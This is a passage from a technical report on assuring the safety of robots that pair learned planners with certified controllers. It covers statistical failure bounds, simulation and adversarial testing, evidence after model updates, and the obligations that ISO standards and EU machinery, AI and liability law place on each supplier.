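An appendix applies the formulas to the care robot with illustrative numbers. The separate rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and their product is 0.787. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional rates might be 0.94 and 0.96, which raises the product to 0.857. With no information about how the failures overlap, the guaranteed minimum is 0.770.

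The appendix also mislabels an upper bound as a lower bound, an error that an integrator should not copy. The formula is an upper bound because it adds back overlapping failures but ignores the cases in which all three layers fail. It gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 with the same inputs. The example's inputs also contradict each other, because the formula that gives 0.857 is exact for the same probability and should give 0.826 too.

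Separate suppliers face a more serious difficulty because the controller's conditional rate depends on which commands reach it. Its maker can't measure that rate before the planner exists, and the rate may change with every new planner. A guarantee that covers every command in the validated envelope avoids this problem. Probabilities seem more useful for the user layer, where no such guarantee is available.

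Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no design with fewer than three separately certified stages can be adequate. Their proof requires the semantic check to finish before the robot observes anything. A rule about authorised rooms can be checked that early, but the robot needs its sensors to tell whether the object in its hand is a metal spoon. Such checks would have to move to a later layer, so the division between layers is less natural for robots than the proof implies.

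### A short argument for a warehouse robot

The following argument is for a robot that carries boxes at up to 1.2 metres per second and takes instructions in ordinary language. It gives the planner no safety rating for collisions. Its numbers come from the stopping formula above.

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot stops before it reaches a person walking toward it | Integrator | Claims 2 to 7, and trials on site with a moving dummy | People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s |
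| 2. It brakes from 1.2 m/s within 0.45 m | Robot maker | Braking tests with a full load | Load at most 60 kg; dry, level floor |
| 3. The scanner detects a person 2.55 m away | Scanner supplier | Detection tests and a performance level d certificate | Clean window; nothing blocks the view |
| 4. Braking starts within 0.25 s of detection | Integrator | Longest delay measured with the computers fully loaded | Nobody changes the software or network |
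| 5. Where shelves limit the view to 1.5 m, the robot drives at no more than 0.62 m/s | Integrator | Survey of every corner and tests of the speed zones | The map and the robot's position are correct |
| 6. No planner command can exceed the speed limit or cancel a stop | Robot maker | Fault tests with extreme, late and missing commands | The planner can't change the safety settings |
| 7. The robot doesn't drive with more than 60 kg | Integrator | Tests of the load sensor, including a broken one | Nobody adds boxes after weighing |
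| 8. The robot doesn't take flammable goods to the charging area | Integrator | Tests of a rule that compares box labels with the destination | Every flammable box has the right label |
| 9. The robot usually puts boxes on the right shelf | Planner's developer | Success rates from trials | No injury depends on this claim |

The integrator should look for gaps in the last column. Claim 7 supports the load assumption in claim 2, but no claim supports the assumption that the floor is dry. If a leaking box reduces the braking deceleration to 1.2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 3.10 metres to stop for the approaching person, but the scanner guarantees only 2.55 metres. The integrator could lower the top speed or add a claim about how staff deal with spills.

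Claim 5 depends on a map that may be out of date, which was also the problem in Or's silent-failure example. The integrator could reduce this dependence by setting the robot's speed from the free view the scanner measures at each moment. The robot would then slow down at a new shelf even if nobody had updated the map. This change would make the scanner's supplier responsible for part of claim 5, and the supplier would have to show that the scanner can tell an open aisle from a blocked view.

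Claim 8 covers a semantic hazard without relying on the planner, but it works only for labelled goods. The planner's developer is responsible only for claim 9. If the integrator later lets the robot carry medicines, putting a box on the wrong shelf could injure someone, and the assumption in claim 9 would no longer hold.

### The objection from confirmation bias

A safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, so its author may look for evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. A well-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined work on its safety case. He recommended that the armed forces rename safety cases "risk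 cases".

Dividing a safety case between suppliers could make this bias worse. Each supplier wants customers to accept its public claims and can keep the supporting argument private. The integrator wants to finish the installation and has little reason to question a claim that fits the rest of the safety case.

One reply is to include objections in the safety case. Version 3 of GSN added symbols for challenges, which the Assurance Case Working Group links to Haddon-Cave's criticism. An engineer can use them to attach a counter-argument or contrary evidence to any claim, and cross out the claim if the challenge succeeds. For the warehouse robot, a reviewer might challenge claim 1 because staff also ride pallet trucks at 3 metres per second. The robot would need 3.95 metres for trucks at that speed, so the claim would stay crossed out until the integrator kept the trucks away or slowed the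 robot.

The symbols record only the challenges that somebody thinks of, and a team that believes in its robot may raise only easy ones. The working group stresses that good notation doesn't make a good argument without review and challenge. Automation has the same limit. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) describes software that builds and checks safety arguments as networks of contracts. Such software could find a claim with no support, but it would probably accept the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second if nobody had entered information about the trucks.

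Another reply is that integrators make these assumptions whether or not they write a safety case, and a written assumption is easier to challenge. This reply is sound if someone does challenge the assumption. That person should not work for the supplier whose claim is under review, and should have time to search for failures as well as read documents. In Damera and colleagues' warehouse simulation, the unsafe design passed all 30 ordinary episodes, and its violations appeared only when the researchers searched for a harder setting.

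## How much evidence a learned planner can supply, and what an update invalidates

Most evidence about a learned planner consists of success rates, usually from a small number of trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of robot policies (trained models that choose a robot's actions) use about 20 to 40 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, 20 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 14%, and 40 can't rule out 7%.

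### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a planner fails dangerously in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance of N episodes in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^N

Setting this chance equal to a small number β and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

p_max = 1 − β^(1/N)

After N episodes without failure, a tester can claim with confidence 1 − β that the planner's failure probability per episode, p, is at most p_max. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), a planner with p above p_max would complete N episodes without failure less than 5% of the time. For large N, p_max is close to 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

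| Episodes without failure | Upper bound on failure probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If one episode fails, the tester needs 77 in total to show the same thing.

For a robot that runs continuously, the equivalent calculation uses hours. At a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so the bound at 95% confidence is

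λ_max ≈ 3/T

Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the hours needed to about 4.7 million.

Makers of safety controllers calculate the failure rate rather than measuring it in tests. They use data on each component, how the components back each other up, and the share of faults the controller detects itself. Nobody has comparable data on the parts of a neural network, so a developer can't calculate a learned planner's failure rate this way.

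Testing can still support modest claims. If an episode takes three minutes, 3,000 episodes take 150 hours, and completing them with no failures shows a rate below one failure per 50 hours of operation. That may be enough to support a claim such as "the robot usually puts boxes on the right shelf", but the limit for level d is 20,000 times stricter.

An integrator can do better by testing the planner and monitor separately. Suppose the planner runs for 3,000 hours without issuing a dangerous command, which shows that it issues fewer than one per thousand hours, and the monitor catches all of 3,000 dangerous test commands, which shows that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. Together, these results imply less than one missed dangerous command per million hours, with at least 90% confidence. This holds only if the test commands resemble the ones this planner would issue when it fails. Since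 the planner issued none in 3,000 hours, testers have to find examples by searching for failures.

### When 3,000 episodes count as 30

The bound assumes that the episodes are independent and that they resemble the robot's actual work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes in each of 30 storeroom layouts. If the layout alone determines whether the planner fails, the 99 repeats in each layout add no information, so the tester has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

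Whether the tests resemble actual work is harder to check. A tester who puts every box back in a neat row between episodes never sees how the planner deals with the mess it left behind. Test instructions can also be unrealistic if engineers write them but tired warehouse staff give the real ones.

### What simulation adds

Simulated episodes are cheap, but a simulator's errors can bias the result. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some episodes both on a real robot and in simulation. Their estimate of the real average score is

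average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first term comes from a large number of simulated episodes, and the second from the pairs.

One study took a model that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Using 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more of them.

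For a second model, π0, the saving depended on where the objects started. With four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. An integrator can't know the correlation in advance, so they need to run some real trials to find out whether the simulator is useful.

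These intervals apply to average scores, and rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose a glossy floor interferes with the real robot's cameras in 4.9% of episodes, and the simulator doesn't reproduce the effect. Sixty real episodes would have a 5% chance of missing it, no matter how many simulated episodes were added. Developers have also started to replace physics simulators with video models, as in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). This makes new scenes easier to create, but Badithela and colleagues warn that such models still hallucinate and have trouble reproducing real physics.

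### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a faster method for VLAs in simulation.

The software first records the path of the robot's hand during a normal task. It then places one hazardous or fragile object near that path and runs the task again. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object toward the point where the hand came closest and repeats the run, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same, and the robot can still complete the task safely.

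Across six models, this produced unsafe behaviour in 64.9% (OpenVLA) to 95.5% (π0.5) of episodes. OpenVLA was also weaker at the ordinary tasks. Most of the unsafe episodes happened while the robot was working on its task, so the models had not simply broken down.

The 95.5% is the failure rate in scenes the software chose to cause trouble. To estimate their effect on ordinary use, an integrator has to multiply that rate by how often such scenes occur. If such a scene comes up once in 10,000 episodes and the model fails in 95% of them, it adds about one failure per 10,500 episodes. Random testing would need more than 31,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, while the search might find it in ten attempts.

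A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it covers only what the software can vary. Zhang and colleagues moved a single object horizontally, so their method would not find a dangerous response to an unusual instruction.

### What monitors add

A monitor can keep collecting evidence after the robot enters service, because every alarm records a situation the planner may have handled badly. Some monitors for VLAs are learned models that use the VLA's internal values to estimate whether it is about to fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes one that also classifies the type of failure. On a real robot, it classified the type correctly in 54.3% of cases for tasks in its training data, but in only 21.7% for new tasks, where guessing would give 20%.

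The alarm threshold has a similar weakness. *SAFE* (2025) sets it using familiar tasks, and acknowledges that the statistical assumption behind it may not hold for unfamiliar ones. An integrator should therefore measure the monitor's misses and false alarms again whenever the robot's tasks change. Retraining the VLA also changes the internal values that the monitor reads, so an update to the planner can invalidate the evidence for its monitor, though not the evidence for a laser scanner.

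### A new planner gives the controller different work

Test results for a controller depend on the planner too. If x stands for a command together with the robot's state when it arrives, the controller's overall failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ P(x) f(x)

Here f(x) is the chance that the controller fails in situation x, and P(x) is how often the planner creates that situation. A new planner changes P(x) even if the controller stays the same. Suppose the controller fails in 0.1% of ordinary situations and 20% of awkward ones. If the planner creates awkward situations 1% of the time, the controller fails in 0.3% of cases. If a new planner creates them 10% of the time, the controller fails in 2.1% of cases, seven times as often.

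*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that pushes obstacles out of its way. A language model plans the steps, and separate learned controllers do the walking and pushing. The pushing controller succeeded in 93.3% of 1,000 simulated scenes drawn from the same range as its training. On the real robot, the planner chose the right sequence of skills in 44 of 45 trials, but the robot completed only 34.

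Ten of those trials needed a sequence that was absent from the planner's training data. The planner got the sequence right in all ten, but the robot succeeded in only four. In one scene, the planner placed the robot at distances from the object that were not covered in the pushing controller's training. In another, it left the object on the robot's right, although the controller had learned to push mostly with the robot's left side. Five trials per scene are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the causes of the failures are clear enough. Jetti and colleagues point out that the planner has no information about what the controllers can do.

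Developers can train the controller on commands from the planner it will work with. *HITCH* (2026) does this for a humanoid so that the robot follows the planner's commands more closely. *SWAP* (2026) instead trains a humanoid's controller on random walking speeds and recorded human postures, then freezes it before adding a planner. The first method probably gives better performance, but it ties the controller's test results to one planner.

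A proof that covers every command in the validated envelope doesn't depend on P(x), so it still holds when the planner changes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) proves that the controller can keep within its limits whatever the learned part proposes, provided the robot behaves as modelled. The paper also reports how often the controller uses those proposals, but these statistics apply only to one fixed model and one range of starting states.

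Even calculated failure rates can depend on the planner. Relays wear out with use, so engineers estimate their failure rate from the expected number of operations per year. If a new planner triggers 50 protective stops a day instead of five, a relay that switches at every stop wears out ten times as fast.

### Adapting a model in hours

Developers can now change a planner much faster than anyone can retest it. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind gives the success rates on two robots that were not in the model's training data before this adaptation.

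| Robot | With the least training data | With the most | Previous model with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 6.7% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | 24.4% | 75.6% | 33.3% |

This is a large improvement, but task success does not measure safety. All the percentages are multiples of 1/45, so each may come from 45 trials. If so, even 45 trials without a dangerous event would show only that such events occur in fewer than 6.4% of episodes.

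Google DeepMind tracked collision rates and motion quality in its safety evaluations, but only for specific robot bodies. An integrator who adapts the model to another body in an afternoon has no such results for the new body, and would need 150 hours of three-minute episodes to reach the 0.1% bound.

### Which evidence survives a change

A change can invalidate a safety claim without causing a visible failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can do this, including fine-tuning, new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different tool and a new group of users. It recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a new robot body or greater physical power may require re-evaluating the whole system.

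| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Proofs and fault tests that cover every command in the envelope | Task success, semantic tests, and how often the monitor has to intervene |
| New robot body | Rules about places and objects; image-based tests of an unchanged reasoning model | Braking, tracking, stopping and payload, and all trials of the action model |
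| Changed prompt or list of skills | The same as for a retrained planner | Semantic tests and task trials, starting with those that the new text affects |
| Changed controller | Image-based tests of the planner; scanner tests | Proofs, fault tests and delays for the changed part, and task trials with the new controller |

Prompt changes are easy to overlook because they leave the model's weights unchanged. But if a robot's payload limit is a sentence in the prompt, deleting that sentence means the planner no longer has the limit. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the system prompt as part of the configuration under assessment, along with the weights, filters and several other settings. It recommends that every reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger a reassessment. Naming these is especially important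 when a planner runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier could change a setting without the integrator noticing.

An interface contract reduces retesting because it shows which claims depend on the changed part. If a new controller meets the old one's contract, the integrator doesn't have to repeat the scanner tests or the building survey.

Checking against the contract can also show that a harmless-looking change is unsafe. Suppose a software update increases the warehouse robot's delay before braking from 0.25 to 0.30 seconds. During the extra 0.05 seconds, the robot and an approaching person move another 14 centimetres closer together. The robot now needs 2.69 metres to stop, but the scanner guarantees detection only up to 2.55 metres. The integrator has to lower the speed or restore the old delay, even though every part still works.

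The safety case for collisions can survive a planner change if it never relied on the planner. The integrator should still check how often the monitor intervenes. If a new planner issues dangerous commands ten times as often, about ten times as many will get through the monitor. The monitor's log shows the increase in rejected commands within days, but not the commands the monitor missed.

### How much old evidence is worth

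Discarding all the old trials after a change seems wasteful, but keeping them all is unsafe. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate partial credit for the old trials when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence beforehand that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season.

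In one numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises the confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would add very little, because it would not remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

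Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Evidence gathered before a planner is retrained should probably be discounted more steeply than eight to one, because weather records can support the claim that summer is easier, but a higher average score doesn't rule out new dangerous behaviors in the retrained model.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced this problem for longer. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes an American approach in which the manufacturer states, before approval, how a learning system will change and within what limits.

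*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes something similar for robots, with the certified state treated as a region instead of a single point. The robot remains compliant while its measured behaviour stays inside the region or within an agreed margin of it. A model that keeps learning may change within limits approved in advance. If the robot's surroundings drift from the original test conditions, it needs recertification even if its software is unchanged. Any confirmed failure that leads to recertification must become one of the new tests.

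The proposal is a draft from a company, Wybe Labs. Eide and Holt accept that nobody can directly observe its central quantity, the distance from the certified region. An integrator therefore has to choose substitutes, such as collision counts or the rate of rejected commands, and the quality of the region depends on that choice.

For the warehouse robot, a change plan could allow retraining on new box shapes but not new skills, higher speeds or other kinds of goods. Each version would have to pass a fixed set of tests before release. *ROBOGATE* (2026) applies such tests in simulation and requires a grasp success rate of at least 92% and no collisions, among other conditions. The collision requirement means little without a number of episodes, since a robot that collides in 3% of episodes could still complete 100 without a collision.

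Guaranteed confidence also falls with each update. For a robot that keeps learning, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a safety guarantee that holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the error probability allowed at each update. The same arithmetic applies to release tests. If an integrator approves 20 versions at 95% confidence each, the guaranteed confidence that all 20 meet the limit is zero. Keeping the overall confidence at 95% requires 99.75% for each version, which takes about 6,000 clean episodes per version instead of 3,000.

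Choosing which version to release by its test result causes a related problem. A version with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 such versions and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The integrator should therefore ask how many versions failed, and run the final test on fresh scenes.

Releasing an update to a few robots first limits the damage if the tests missed something. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that robots sharing the same model can all fail in the same way, and argues that the safety case should cover version approval and the authority to go back to an earlier version. In a fleet of 100, ten robots working 300 hours each without a dangerous command would show a rate of such commands below one per thousand hours before the other 90 received the update. If the integrator goes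 back to the old planner, the earlier evidence applies again only if the rest of the configuration is also the same as before. If the integrator changed the prompt and the controller's firmware in the meantime, nobody has tested the old planner with those changes.

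## What standards, certifiers and the law require of each party

An integrator can write an interface contract, measure a monitor's false alarms and retest every new planner, but much of this work is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it. Standards are also voluntary in principle, but they become hard to avoid when a buyer writes them into a contract or when following them is the easiest way to show that a machine is legal. The integrator needs to know whether each requirement covers the planner, the controller or the interface, and which company has to act on it.

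### Standards for controllers and for AI near safety functions

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published new editions of both its parts in 2025. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot, meaning the arm and its controller. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds a gripper, a task and a workplace. ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels, applies to any circuit or software that carries out a safety function, whoever supplies it.

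These standards cover the controller well. A learned planner comes under ISO 13849 only if it performs a safety function. ISO 10218-2 covers the planner indirectly by requiring the integrator to assess the risks of the whole application, but it gives no method for validating a planner that accepts any sentence as an instruction.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI directly. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function:

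- Level A: the AI is part of the system that performs the function, such as a learned model that detects people for a protective stop.
- Level B: engineers use the AI to develop such a system.
- Level C: the AI isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often.
- Level D: engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough to rule out any effect.

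A planner above a certified controller usually belongs at level C. In the warehouse safety case, the robot maker showed that no planner command can exceed the speed limit or cancel a stop. This partly supports assigning level D, but it doesn't limit how often the planner makes a stop necessary.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements, so strictly speaking nobody can be certified to it. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow. NVIDIA, which says it leads that work, still described the specification as "upcoming" in June 2026.

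UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, starts from the whole system instead. The developer has to write a safety case for the learned parts and everything they connect to, and an independent assessor has to review it. UL 4600 is voluntary and doesn't apply to robot arms or humanoids, but an integrator could use its long lists of topics to look for gaps in a robot's safety case.

### Standards for robots that balance

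The storeroom humanoid doesn't fit any of the older robot standards. According to a 2025 proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, an early stage at which the text can still change a lot. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Until the standard is published, a company can claim to follow the draft but can't have a humanoid certified to the standard.

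The draft covers only the robot. A second part, on integration, will follow separately and will probably cover most questions about combining a bought-in planner with a balance controller. The draft also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, so a humanoid could meet every requirement and still be unsafe when carrying them near people. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

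A European version is also in preparation. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links the project to the EU's new machinery law. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Who is the manufacturer under EU machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding law and applies to finished machines, partly completed machines, and some related products such as safety components.

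Robot arms such as those from Universal Robots count as partly completed machinery until someone adds a tool and a task. The arm's maker must meet the safety requirements relevant at that stage and supply assembly instructions. The integrator that turns the arm into a finished machine is the manufacturer of that machine, even if it builds a single robot for its own warehouse. The integrator must then assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

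A planner is software without moving parts, so it can't be machinery or partly completed machinery. Its developer has duties under the regulation only if it sells the planner separately as a safety component. Software counts as a safety component only if it is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can function without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A planner that only decides which box to fetch doesn't meet this definition, so the regulation doesn't require its developer to give the integrator anything, including test results.

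The requirements for the finished machine cover the interface without naming it. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, the robot must not drop what it is holding, and the safety-related controls must work coherently across an assembly of machines. The arm that dropped a watering can would have broken the rule about dropping loads, even though its planner and safety filter both worked as designed.

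For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must also keep the robot within its defined "task and movement space". A controller can enforce the movement space by limiting the robot's position. The task space is harder to enforce if the robot accepts any instruction, so the integrator has a legal reason to offer a fixed set of skills.

The regulation requires a machine to cut the power to the motors concerned after a normal stop, which would make a standing humanoid fall. It also allows an "operational stop" with the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. That may suit a humanoid that has to keep its balance, but the manufacturer would still need to show what happens if the balance controller fails during the stop.

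### Can a planner with no safety function avoid outside assessment?

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but those whose products fall into the six categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. Two of these categories cover products "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine.

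A developer can't avoid this by declaring that its planner has no safety function if the planner performs one in the finished robot. Under the regulation, a safety function must serve a protective measure. If the integrator's risk assessment relies on the planner to refuse to take flammable goods to the charging area, the planner performs a safety function, even if the developer states otherwise in the model card. If a separate program compares the box labels with the destination, as in the warehouse safety case, the planner doesn't perform one.

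| Component | Safety function? | Notified body required? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that chooses boxes, while a scanner and monitor protect people | No | Not because of the planner |
| Planner whose refusals are the only protection against a fire | Yes | Yes, if the model counts as self-evolving |
| Neural network that keeps a humanoid upright during a protective stop | Yes | Yes, if the network counts as self-evolving |
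| Learned person detector, sold separately for protective stops | Yes | Yes, if the model counts as self-evolving |
| Conventional laser scanner for detecting people | Yes | Only if its maker hasn't fully applied suitable harmonised standards |

The last row comes from Part B of the same annex, which covers logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. According to draft minutes from the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026), makers of Part B products may declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite harmonised standards under the new regulation.

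It is also unclear which models count as self-evolving. Most VLAs have fixed weights while the robot works, so if the term covers only models that keep learning in use, these VLAs could perform a safety function without triggering outside assessment. Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and argues that a model trained before deployment and then fixed may still count. Intertek sells certification services, so a wide reading would bring it business. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, equates the regulation's wording with "self-learning" and gives the example of a robot that learns from experience to avoid obstacles better. That fits the narrow reading better but doesn't settle the question.

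The wide reading makes more sense for safety, because a fixed neural network that detects people is just as hard to specify and verify as one that was learning until recently. The Commission's guide to the regulation may help. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, reports that the Commission expects to publish it in the fourth quarter of 2026. The notified bodies have also written a sheet on these two categories, number 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It isn't law, but an integrator should check it before relying on the narrow reading.

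A manufacturer can sell a robot without an outside assessment of its planner if the planner has no safety function. The manufacturer must still identify the ways the planner could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and deal with each of them.

An integrator who adds a learned check for dangerous instructions and relies on it may have to pay for an outside assessment, while one who leaves the check out and prints a warning in the manual may not. This gives integrators an incentive to leave the check out. The regulation limits this by requiring the manufacturer to first remove hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the risks that remain. A warning is therefore not an acceptable substitute for a locked cabinet that would have kept the robot away from the knives.

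### When a new planner makes the robot a new machine

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that modification. The change can be purely digital, so a new planner could qualify, but only if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The machine must also need either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures for its stability or strength.

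The definition of a substantial modification fits mechanical hazards better than semantic ones. Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot installs a new planner that makes it drive faster through narrow aisles. If the robot then needs another scanner and new logic in the safety controller, the change is probably a substantial modification. But suppose the new planner instead lets the robot pick up knives, and the owner responds by locking the knives away. The hazard is new, but the change may fall outside the definition because the safety controls and the robot's structure stay the same.

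The regulation also requires the control system to log the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and to keep the log for five years after each upload. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, the control system must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. Neither rule covers a planner with no safety function. After an accident, investigators might therefore have a complete record of the monitor's decisions but nothing from the planner that caused the monitor to act, so an integrator should record the planner's commands even though neither rule requires it.

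### What the AI omnibus changed

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI won't apply directly to machinery. The act was originally going to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation to high-risk AI in machines, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the AI omnibus, moved machinery from Section A of the act's Annex I to Section B on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer won't, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

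The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, integrators will work under the Machinery Regulation without them.

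Many planners will probably fall outside the additions, which cover AI that the act classifies as high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. The omnibus defines a safety component broadly, to include any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A planner that might put a metal spoon in a microwave could meet that definition even if its developer never gave it a safety purpose, although the omnibus also gives some weight to the developer's stated purpose.

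However, the machine must also require third-party assessment, and a planner without a safety function doesn't trigger that requirement. The same declaration can therefore take a planner out of both sets of rules. Lawyers may argue about the details, but an integrator shouldn't expect the AI Act to produce safety evidence for such a planner.

### Written agreements with the planner's developer

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the closest thing in EU law to the agreement an integrator needs. The provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a model or component inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act.

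The omnibus also spells out a developer's duties when another company turns the developer's AI system into a high-risk one. The developer must provide enough documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. For a robot, this information could include the planner's success rates with a safety filter switched on and the range of commands it issues. The omnibus makes a breach of these duties punishable by a fine.

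The original developer can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses of Gemini Robotics ER 2 isn't quite such a statement, but a developer could add one to a model card in a single sentence.

Article 25 doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery now that machinery is in Section B, and it isn't among the articles that the Commission's additions must reflect. It can still apply to a robot covered by a law that remains in Section A, such as a surgical robot that counts as a medical device. The integrator of a warehouse robot has to negotiate its own contract, and the car industry's development interface agreement is a good model for it.

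The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. This may help the integrator if it covers the language model underneath a planner, but it is unlikely to describe how the planner behaves when a particular arm rejects a command.

### Who pays when the interface fails

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an accident. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale or into use after that date. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

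A person injured by a defective robot can claim from its manufacturer. They can also claim from the maker of a defective component that made the robot defective, if the component became part of the robot under the robot manufacturer's control. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the person can recover the full amount from any of them. The developer of a planner can't use contract terms to exclude this liability toward the injured person, but its warnings may affect how much safety people were entitled to expect.

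The integrator is likely to bear the most liability for interface faults. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. Suppose the falling watering can breaks someone's foot. If nobody programmed the gripper to wait until the arm arrived, the defect is probably in the integrator's design and not in the planner or the filter. With a written interface contract, the integrator could at least show which supplier had promised to prevent this.

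The directive also makes it easier to bring a claim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. An integrator that can't explain why its planner issued a command could lose a case because of such a presumption. That risk may give integrators a stronger reason than the Machinery Regulation does to demand evidence from planner developers.

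### The United States and China

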